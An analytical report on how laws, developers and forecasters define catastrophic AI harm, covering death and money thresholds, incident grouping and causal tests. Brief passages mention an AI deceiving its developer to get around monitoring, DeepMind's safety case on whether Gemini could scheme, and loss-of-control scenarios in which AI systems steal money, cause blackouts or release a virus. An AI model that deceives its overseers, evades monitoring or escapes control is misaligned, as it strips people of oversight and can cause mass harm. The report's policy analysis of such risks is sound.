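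*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a threshold of more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and had to involve a capability on a separate list of "dangerous capabilities". The committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), describes a nearly final version of the bill. That version lowers the threshold to 50 people, requires a single incident and includes the three routes in the definition itself.

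| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People dead or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Unit | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human supervision |
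| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if someone dies or suffers injury |
| Exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost share value | Absent | Present |

The September analysis lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They had also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the lower casualty threshold, which widened the definition.

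The September definition lowered the number from 100 to 50, but it doesn't cover every event that the July version did. It adds some, such as the release of a chemical weapon that kills 70 people, and excludes others. In the invented case, criminals used an AI agent to black out parts of two countries, killing 64 people in two attacks ten days apart. Under the July wording, the two blackouts could have formed one course of conduct, and it would have been enough for the agent to assist the hackers, but the total would have needed another 37 serious injuries. Under the September wording, the 64 deaths pass the threshold only if both blackouts are one incident, and none of them count if the criminals were directing the agent closely. Because each definition covers events that the other excludes, either could be the more likely to be met.

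Summaries of the law can also mislead. The opening pages of both committee analyses define catastrophic risks by the number of "deaths" they would cause, without mentioning serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the statute's threshold but not the one in the summaries. This makes a large difference to a forecast, because many kinds of attack injure far more people than they kill.

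The low threshold makes more sense given what the law requires. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report certain incidents. The law sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. The legislature would probably have set a higher threshold if crossing it meant a ban rather than more paperwork.

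According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the bill's scope, arguing that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can also build dangerous models. The objection was partly about revenue, which affects a developer's duties but not the definition of catastrophic risk. It applies better to the computing threshold, because a disaster involving a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the main definition however many people it killed. The legislature accepted part of the point, stating in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

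### New York's RAISE Act

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that New York's original bill instead regulated "critical harm" that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". The threshold was 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. The harm could come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could also come from an AI system that acted with limited human intervention and did something that, if done by a person, would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

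Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and changed the threshold from 100 people to more than 50. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the official text of the definitions, now gives catastrophic risk the same threshold, three routes and exclusions as in California. A separate section of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, contains the rule that lost share value doesn't count.

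As in California, the definition with the lower threshold covers fewer ways of causing the harm. An AI system that ran a chemical plant with gross negligence and killed 200 people might have caused "critical harm" under the first version. The final version requires something like murder or assault, and negligence usually doesn't qualify.

The two states now differ mainly in procedure. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, though both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but it doesn't require the victims to be there.

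The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but legislators may soon change it. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports on a proposed second version with independent audits and possible limits on computing resources. Law firms' summaries of the act also vary in accuracy. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) applies a condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk" to loss of control, but the statute applies it only to models that deceive their developers. A question writer who copied the summary would therefore set a stricter test than the statute does.

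### The EU's serious incidents and systemic risks

The EU's AI Act has two definitions that an analyst might borrow for different purposes. One of them, "serious incident" in Article 3(49), covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline for reporting an incident to regulators depends on the type of harm. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer of a general-purpose model has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

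This threshold is far too low for a forecast of catastrophe. The chance of at least one serious incident somewhere in the EU next year is probably close to 100%, so forecasting it wouldn't help anyone choose between policies. But if regulators published the reports with death tolls, forecasters could use them to study how often small incidents grow into large ones.

The definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) looks closer to catastrophe. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the "value chain", the companies that build on one another's products. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, gives the example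 of a manufacturer that builds someone else's model into a product, where the model could influence clinical decisions. A fault in one widely used model could reach the patients of many manufacturers at once.

The definition gives no number for "significant", so the detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must always assess four specified systemic risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile their own list of other risks that could be systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions major accidents and harm to democratic processes among the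 examples.

The second step works as a catch-all category, which SB 53 lacks. A kind of harm that nobody foresaw in 2025 can be a systemic risk in the EU as soon as a developer identifies it, while California would have to fit it into one of SB 53's three routes or amend the law. The open list suits a developer looking for dangers in its own model, but it would be awkward in a forecasting question because two developers could compile different lists and both comply.

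The Code asks developers to forecast capabilities rather than catastrophes. Developers that have defined tiers of systemic risk for their models must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they can draw on surveys and on estimates made with other developers. These forecasts are easier to resolve than forecasts of a catastrophe because a company can test whether its own model has reached a tier. They don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though, since a model may reach a tier and never hurt anyone, either because the company's safeguards work or because nobody tries to misuse it.

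### What developers mean by severe harm

Developers wrote their definitions to decide which capabilities to test for and when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, this is at least 40 times SB 53's threshold for deaths and injuries and 200 times its threshold for economic damage. OpenAI applies further criteria to choose which of these harms it tracks.

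Anthropic's 2023 policy gave similar figures as examples, and its causal test was unusually strict. The model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation had to be impossible without the model. Read literally, the first condition would exclude an attack by a terrorist who used the model's advice to make a weapon, because the terrorist would be the direct cause. But help with such weapons was one of the policy's main concerns, so the wording evidently described a kind of danger in general terms. It would need rewriting before anyone could use it to settle a forecast.

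Google DeepMind's framework describes capabilities that could lead to "severe harm" without setting a numerical threshold. The company can still use this definition because its own staff decide whether a model has the capability, but an outside forecaster couldn't tell whether an attack that killed 300 people counted as severe.

xAI's definition is closer to the American laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Injuries don't count towards the 100. The same framework mentions that AI systems might develop values at odds with humanity's interests and do widespread harm, but the numerical definition covers only malicious use by people. Using it for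 a forecast would leave out a risk that xAI itself describes.

SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even if they use a different threshold for their own purposes. An attack that killed 200 people with a model's expert help would easily meet California's definition but fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. The law also requires these developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so a definition borrowed from a company may change before the forecast resolves.

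### Why a legal trigger can make a poor forecasting target

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are hard to use in forecasts largely because they define catastrophic risk as a risk, which can exist for years without anyone being hurt, and a forecaster needs an event. The nearest thing in the statutes is one kind of "critical safety incident", which is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. But the risk must have been "foreseeable and material", so a disaster that nobody expected might not qualify. Such surprises are a large part of what a forecaster of catastrophes worries about, so it is safer to keep the threshold and the routes to harm but delete the word "foreseeable".

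The other kinds of critical safety incident require much less harm. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts if it leads to one injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reporting these incidents to a regulator is sensible because they may precede something worse, but a forecaster who counted every report as a catastrophe would greatly overstate the number of catastrophes.

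Several of the conditions also depend on facts that outsiders rarely have, such as how much computing power went into a model or how closely people were supervising an agent. Official records may not provide these facts, because both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries from January 2027, and New York's regulator will do so from January 2028, but both will anonymise and aggregate the incidents. Someone judging a forecast question on whether a catastrophic risk under SB 53 had materialised by 2030 might know that 60 people had died in a cyberattack but be unable to tell whether the attack met the definition.

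Each condition lowers the probability, and together they can lower it a great deal. Take an invented forecaster who sees a 20% chance that, by 2030, some event involving AI will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. To keep the sum simple, assume there will be one such event at most. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model involved would be above the computing threshold. If so, there is a 50% chance that the harm would come by one of the three routes, and then an 80% chance that no exclusion would apply. The probability of an event that fits SB 53 is:

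0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.056

That is 5.6%, a little over a quarter of the original figure, even though the forecaster's views about AI have not changed. If there were also only a 50% chance that public evidence would show that every condition had been met, the probability of a "yes" would fall to 2.8%.

Statutory definitions can change during the forecast period. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. A higher computing threshold would remove some models from the definition without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Question writers can avoid this problem by quoting the statute as it stood on a given date instead of referring only to "SB 53".

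### The Belfer Center's borrowed threshold

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center wrote a "pre-mortem" on a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, working through in advance how one might happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, defines such an attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. He says the team chose these thresholds because some frontier AI laws use them.

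This choice meant the researchers didn't have to defend a figure of their own, and it connects their findings to duties that developers already have. They left out the parts of the legal definition that cause forecasters the most trouble, so their definition describes an event and has no computing threshold. The lack of a threshold matters for their conclusions because Casper expects most of the danger to come from models that anyone can download and from closed models with weak safeguards. Casper puts the best downloadable models about six months behind the closed ones, and some of the models that worry the team could well fall below California's computing threshold.

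Restricting the event to terrorism leaves out accidents, loss of control and attacks by criminals who only want money, including the invented blackouts. This is reasonable for a study of terrorism, but a reader who sees the familiar figures of 50 people and $1 billion might assume the study covers everything the laws do.

The borrowed threshold also does less to limit which events count in the study than it does in the laws. Terrorists have often killed or injured more than 50 people without any help from AI. The truck attack in Nice in 2016, for example, killed 86. Whether such an attack belongs in the study therefore depends on the word "AI-enabled", but the definition as Casper gives it does not require, as the laws do, that the model materially contribute. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making harmful compounds such as ricin. If attackers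 did the same and then killed 60 people with an ordinary bomb, one analyst could call the attack AI-enabled because the attackers had used a chatbot while planning it, and another could exclude it because the chatbot's answers had played no part in the deaths.

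## Setting the severity threshold in deaths, money or population

The Belfer Center's researchers took their figures of 50 people and $1 billion from existing laws. An analyst who sets a new threshold has to choose the numbers and also define who counts as a victim and which losses count as damage. A threshold that uses both deaths and money also implies a monetary value for each death, which drafters rarely state.

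### Counting people

Most thresholds for AI harm use a number of deaths, such as 50 or 1,000. For the largest catastrophes, forecasters often use a share of humanity instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a global catastrophe is that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, measured against the population when those five years begin. That is about 820 million deaths at today's population of about 8.2 billion, and the number would rise with the population. A fixed count is easier to check, but a share keeps questions about 2030 and 2100 comparable.

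Two definitions can use the same percentage and still require a catastrophe to kill different numbers of people. The LessWrong post *probability of ai caused disaster* quotes a Metaculus question about whether the human population will fall by at least 10% in five years or less. Roughly 60 million people die in an ordinary year. If those deaths count towards the institute's 10%, they make up about 300 million of the 820 million over five years, and a catastrophe only has to add about 520 million. On the Metaculus question, births more than offset ordinary deaths, so a sudden catastrophe would have to kill about 820 million people, and one spread over five years would have to kill more than a billion unless birth rates fell.

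A severity threshold also needs a rule for injuries. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the institute's 50-death threshold doesn't count injuries. For MIT's expert ranking of AI risks, MIT FutureTech gave experts a table with five levels of severity. Injuries without loss of life reach only the second-lowest level, "minor", however many people are hurt. An attack that seriously injured 10,000 people and killed nobody would therefore count as minor physical harm in the MIT study, but the number injured would be about 200 times SB 53's threshold.

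### Counting money

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts property damage or loss. Many forecasting questions count "economic damage", a broader category. An outage that stopped factories and airlines for a week might destroy very little property but cost billions in lost business.

The widest readings of economic damage include falls in share prices. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the loss of roughly $1 trillion in the technology sector after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular would count as AI damage. The reply was that two of the questions in the comparison did not explicitly exclude it, though their creators probably hadn't meant to include it. One of the two asked whether an AI-related disaster would kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage, so on a literal reading the fall in share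 prices could have met the threshold without any deaths.

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, $1 billion in 25 years will buy what about $540 million buys now, so SB 53's threshold will become easier to meet unless legislators raise it. Question writers can avoid this by naming a base year. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. A second Metaculus question with the same opening uses 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

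A sum can also be large for one economy and small for another. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87% of the island's annual output, according to figures that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected for a study of how people might lose control of AI. The same loss would be about 0.3% of US output. Maria would have fallen short of the Forecasting Research Institute's $100 billion threshold on damage alone, although few disasters have hurt a local economy so badly. Share of output is probably the better measure for an analyst who cares whether a society can recover. The institute's threshold is also high compared with cybercrime losses, at nearly five times the total that the FBI reported for 2025.

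### The implied price of a death

Most definitions join deaths and money with "or", so an event counts if it meets either threshold. Dividing the money threshold by the death threshold gives the financial loss that counts as equal to one death under that definition.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | 100,000 |
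| Metaculus, lower pair | 100 deaths | $1 billion | 10 million |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 20 million |
| Metaculus, higher pair | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | 200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | 50 deaths | $100 billion | 2 billion |

The highest rate is 20,000 times the lowest. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, which is close to the rates in SB 53 and the lower Metaculus pair.

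The drafters probably didn't choose these rates deliberately. Between the California State Assembly's analyses of July and September 2025, SB 53's threshold fell from 100 people to 50, while its monetary threshold stayed at $1 billion. This doubled the implied value of a life from $10 million to $20 million, but nothing in the bill's history suggests that legislators intended that change.

The rate still determines which events a definition counts. Four invented events, which cause only property damage and meet the definitions' other conditions, illustrate this.

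| Event | SB 53 | Forecasting Research Institute | MIT FutureTech | Metaculus, lower | Metaculus, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths, $300 million | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No deaths, $3 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 20,000 deaths, $40 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No deaths, $150 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The MIT definition counts the $150 billion loss as catastrophic but excludes the event that killed 20,000 people. The higher pair of Metaculus thresholds does the reverse. Raising both numbers in a definition can therefore change which kind of harm counts most, as well as how severe an event must be to qualify.

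In a forecast, the easier condition can account for nearly all of the probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of an AI event that kills a million people and a 10% chance of one that does $100 billion of damage, and believes that any event with a million deaths would also do that much damage. The chance of a "catastrophic" event is then 10%, and nine-tenths of that comes from events that kill fewer than a million people, perhaps none. The LessWrong post describes a possible real case, in which traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a higher probability to an AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage than to one with 100,000 deaths. According to the post, the probabilities differed partly because of the money condition and partly because the million-death question also counted deliberate misuse of AI.

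The MIT table lists ten types of harm, including privacy breaches and damage to democratic norms, and experts had to use the highest level reached by any type. "Severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a loss the size of Hurricane Maria's has no level. A "severe" event starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death, ten times the figure for a catastrophic event.

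Question writers can avoid "or" by converting all harms into a single total. Another Manifold question in the LessWrong post sets a threshold of $1 billion of damage for an AI disaster and counts each death as $10 million. An accident with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage would total $1.1 billion and meet that threshold, but it would meet neither condition of a "100 deaths or $1 billion" rule. Adding the harms together makes more sense than ignoring one of them, but the question writer has to openly defend the dollar value assigned to a death.

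### A scale with six levels

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, applied to AI a method that engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. Their scale has six levels of harm, which they derived from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it:

upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded

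Each level ends where the next begins. F(8) is 21, so level 1 ends at about 20 deaths. F(9) is 34, so level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, which they round to 700. F(10) is 55, so level 3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Dollars per death | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 10 million | A bad multi-car crash, a $20 million theft |
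| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 10 million | A plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 10 million | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant as $400 billion) | 1 million (10 million if corrected) | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 10 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | 0.8 million | A third world war |

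The $40 billion damage threshold for level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion. The levels on either side use $10 million per death, and at that rate level 4's threshold of 40,000 deaths would correspond to $400 billion. Hurricane Katrina is also given as an example of level 3, although it did well over $100 billion of damage and would belong in level 4 if that level began at $40 billion. Correcting the figure would move a $100 billion loss from level 4 to level 3. The table appears to have at least one other error, because its threshold for job losses rises from 300 people at level 1 to 12 million at level 4, then drops to 15,000 at level 5.

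The low price at level 6 probably has a different explanation. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion, about ten times all the wealth in the world. No event could do that much damage, so the price per death has to fall somewhere near the top of the scale.

The gaps between levels widen from a factor of 20 to more than 140. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern to reflect how harm from AI could cascade through society, and they chose a starting point in the Fibonacci sequence that would make the levels practical to use. The formula makes the spacing regular, but the position of each boundary still depends on their judgement. The scale's greater advantage is that assessors can see its exchange rates and dispute them. Someone who thinks Brexit shouldn't share a level with the Iraq War can object to equating $10 million of economic loss with one death.

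### Pricing every scenario in dollars

Stix and colleagues used money as the only measure. They searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, found 40, and judged 12 specific enough for a cost estimate. They took their lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. They call events below this boundary "deviation", human extinction "strict loss of control", and everything in between "bounded loss of control".

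| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | The low end of "billions" |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs for 2.74 million more US adults with an anxiety disorder |
| AI systems black out parts of the US and the EU for three months | $2.26 trillion | The value of the undelivered electricity |
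| An AI system releases a deadly virus | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each |
| Humanity dies out | $543.5 trillion | The average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that used $50,000 per life |

The figure of $50,000 per death comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 work on catastrophes, and is 1/400 of the figure implied by SB 53. At $50,000 per death, an event with no other costs would need 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion, compared with 140 at $10 million per death. The email assistant passes the boundary without killing anyone, so it falls in the same category as a virus that kills a quarter of humanity. The cost estimate for the blackout scenario covers only electricity, so it doesn't include deaths.

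Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect measure and suggest alternatives based on health or wellbeing. The costs they assign are useful for roughly ranking very different scenarios, since the virus costs about 19,000 times as much as a year of the email assistant. These costs are much less useful for deciding whether an event that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people should count as a catastrophe.

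### When a developer gives no number

Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It did not define severe harm in the safety case. In a separate paper, DeepMind counted threats to humanity's existence as severe harm but not harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes. It left society to decide where to draw the line between them.

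*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the work of six outside reviewers who could not test the claim without a definition. They looked at New York's RAISE Act and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which defines severe harm as billions of pounds of economic impact, 101 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. They then set their own threshold at more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

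The reviewers argued that DeepMind should have specified how much harm counts as severe, since society has not agreed on a threshold. This seems right for a safety case, because a claim that a model can't cause severe harm is easier to defend when "severe" is defined more extremely. But the reviewers' threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. If DeepMind had much larger disasters in mind, a plausible route to a $1 billion loss would refute the reviewers' version of the claim but not DeepMind's.

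### The objection that thresholds are arbitrary

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticises developers for setting thresholds without rigorous justification. Her main example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. She asks why the line should be at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who has the authority to put a value on human life. A company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its system fell into a lower risk class with weaker rules. Countries that adopted different thresholds could also come into conflict. Kasirzadeh recommends that international working groups, including AI researchers, economists and ethicists, justify the figures and decide how often to review them.

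A few thresholds have a reason behind them. One Metaculus question in the LessWrong post is about whether humanity will fall below 5,000 people. The post relates this number to research on the smallest populations that can survive in the wild, for which the median estimate across species is 4,169. There is no similar reason to set a threshold at 50 deaths rather than 40 or 100. Expert groups could make such a choice more legitimate, but they couldn't discover a correct number, because harm increases gradually and the threshold depends on its purpose.

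Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by reporting several thresholds side by side. They might give a 20% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths, 8% for at least 1,000, 2% for at least 100,000 and 0.5% for at least a million. A developer who preferred the last figure could quote it, but readers would see the others next to it. Similarly, Håvard Hegre has proposed forecasting a full range of death tolls in armed conflict, and MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among its five levels of severity.

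Using several thresholds also makes errors easier to find, because readers can check the forecasts against each other. In the LessWrong post, Manifold traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second figure can't be higher than the first, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. The markets had few traders, so a small inconsistency isn't surprising.

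This method works best when deaths and money have separate scales. The points MIT's experts gave to "catastrophic" don't show how much of the risk came from mass death rather than financial loss or the collapse of privacy. A forecaster who reports one set of probabilities for deaths and another for financial damage doesn't need to put a price on a life.

Legislators have less room to do this, because a company has to know whether a duty applies to it. They can attach different duties to different levels of harm, but each duty still needs a threshold. Kasirzadeh's concern about convenient thresholds therefore applies most to laws and company policies, where changing the threshold changes what a developer must do.

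## Deciding what is one incident and whether AI caused it

A threshold of 50 deaths only works if the definition also states which deaths count as one incident. If one fault in an AI system kills 90 people in 70 hospitals, an analyst could record one incident, 70 or 90. The analyst also has to decide whether AI caused the deaths, since doctors and hospital managers also contributed to them.

### When many harms make one incident

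Suppose the system recommends drug doses and the fault makes some of them too high. The 90 deaths occur over eight months, with no more than three in any hospital and no more than five in any 72 hours. Whether they count as a catastrophic incident depends on the rule for grouping deaths into incidents.

| Deaths belong together if they share | Largest incident | At least 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
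| Nothing (each patient is separate) | 1 death | No |
| A hospital | 3 deaths | No |
| A 72-hour period | 5 deaths | No |
| An underlying fault | 90 deaths | Yes |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines the "single incident" it requires. Their lists of routes would probably exclude this accident anyway, but the same difficulty arises with crimes they do cover. If an unsupervised AI agent attacked a different hospital's computers every week, and each attack killed two people, 104 people would die in a year. On a narrow reading, each attack would be a separate incident, and none would come near the threshold.

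Incident databases have no fixed unit either. Hoffmann (2025) explains in the CSET study *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that one entry in the AI Incident Database can hold many separate harms, because some entries follow news stories that combine related events. Hoffmann's examples include COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and over two years it probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. A forecaster who took a base rate from database entries could count all those decisions as one event.

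Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the main hand-edited incident databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months or years with no triggering event.

Insurers have long experience with this problem, because the number of events affects how much they pay. A policy often makes the customer bear the first part of each event's cost and caps what the insurer pays for the rest. Suppose the customer bears the first $10 million per event and the cap is $50 million per event. If twenty losses of $2 million each count as separate events, the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one event, it pays $30 million. But if the losses are $20 million each, treating them as one event reduces the insurer's payment from $200 million to $50 million.

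Insurance contracts therefore contain rules that group losses by time, by cause or by both. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, commonly treat all damage from one storm within 72 hours as a single event. Other contracts group every loss from one original cause, even if the losses are months apart. The wording can change payouts by billions of dollars. After two hijacked planes destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001, American courts treated the attack as one occurrence for insurers whose policy form grouped losses from a series of similar causes. A jury found that it was two occurrences for nine other insurers, whose policies did not define "occurrence".

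A forecaster of AI incidents could combine both kinds of rule, for example by grouping harms from the same fault or the same attackers within twelve months. A cause rule needs something like this time limit, because a cause as general as "the release of a chatbot" could merge thousands of unrelated harms. Grouping by place is less useful, since one model can run in every country at once.

A broad grouping rule makes it more likely that at least one incident will pass the threshold, but reduces the total number of incidents. An analyst therefore can't apply a base rate from a source that counts each victim separately to a forecast that counts each attack. In October 2026, for instance, a ransomware attack on the Japanese cloud provider IDC Frontier disabled the virtual servers of 495 companies and local governments, according to @IT's *クラウドの「中枢」を奪われたら何が起きる？* (2026). The source would record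 this as 495 incidents, while the forecast would treat it as one.

### Five causal tests

After grouping the harms, the analyst chooses a causal test. The commonly used tests range roughly from loose to strict.

| Test | What it admits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| AI was implicated | Any harm with an AI system somewhere in the story | Harm with no AI involved |
| AI materially contributed | Harm to which AI added something substantial, even if other causes mattered more | Trivial help and coincidence |
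| The harm would not have happened but for AI | Harm for which AI was necessary, including most misuse that depends on it | Harm that people would have done anyway |
| AI was the principal cause | Harm in which AI mattered more than any person or other cause | Most attacks in which a person chose the target |
| AI malfunctioned without human intent | Errors and loss of control | All deliberate attacks, and harm from systems that worked as intended |

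SB 53 uses the second test. Editors at the AI Incident Database use a version of the third. A Metaculus question on events "precipitated by AI malfunction" uses a test close to the fifth.

Moving down the table doesn't always shrink the set of events. If terrorists make a poison by following a model's instructions, but a chemist in the group could have given them the same instructions, the model contributed materially to the attack, but the attack would have happened without it. Conversely, an AI route planner that happened to send a bus past a bomb would be a "but for" cause of the passengers' deaths, although it contributed nothing to the attack.

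Courts have accepted material contribution partly because people often can't separate one cause from another. In a 1956 case, a British steelworker got a lung disease by breathing dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. Nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had contributed materially to the disease.

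An analyst using the "but for" test needs to specify whether to imagine the world without one developer's model or without any AI. If criminals could have switched to any of ten equally capable models, their attack would not count under the first version of the test but might under the second. The definition also has to cover harm that would have happened without AI, but later or on a smaller scale. If attackers would have reached 5 companies by hand but reached 500 with AI, the analyst could count the damage to all 500 or only to the extra 495.

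The principal-cause test is the hardest to apply, because it requires ranking causes that may all have been necessary. Li and colleagues describe court cases in which lawyers filed documents containing information that a language model had made up. This happened only because the model invented the information and the lawyers didn't check it, so two people applying the test could agree on every fact and still disagree about which cause was the principal one.

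### What a malfunction test would leave out

Hoffmann examined more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database and derived six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. The study's causal rule requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, but doesn't require a malfunction. A definition that required a malfunction without human intent would exclude most of the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What happens | Passes the malfunction test? |
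|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as making fake nude images | No |
| AI misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harm, for example to write malware | No |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes a system misbehave | No, because the attacker intends it |
| AI failures | A system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | Yes |
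| Failures of human oversight | A person fails to notice or correct a problem | Only if the system also malfunctioned |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage because of where or how people use it | No |

Integration harm is the easiest to overlook. Chicago's police adopted a gunshot detection system, and over the next six years they sent officers out on its alerts about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. If someone died because of such a delay, the death could pass the "but for" test even though the system had detected gunshots correctly.

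Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 entries and found AI failures in 89 of them, so a malfunction test would count fewer than half. In 48 others, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm, because outsiders usually can't see which model a system runs on. Not knowing the model matters more for a legal definition like SB 53's, which covers only models above a certain size, than for the five causal tests.

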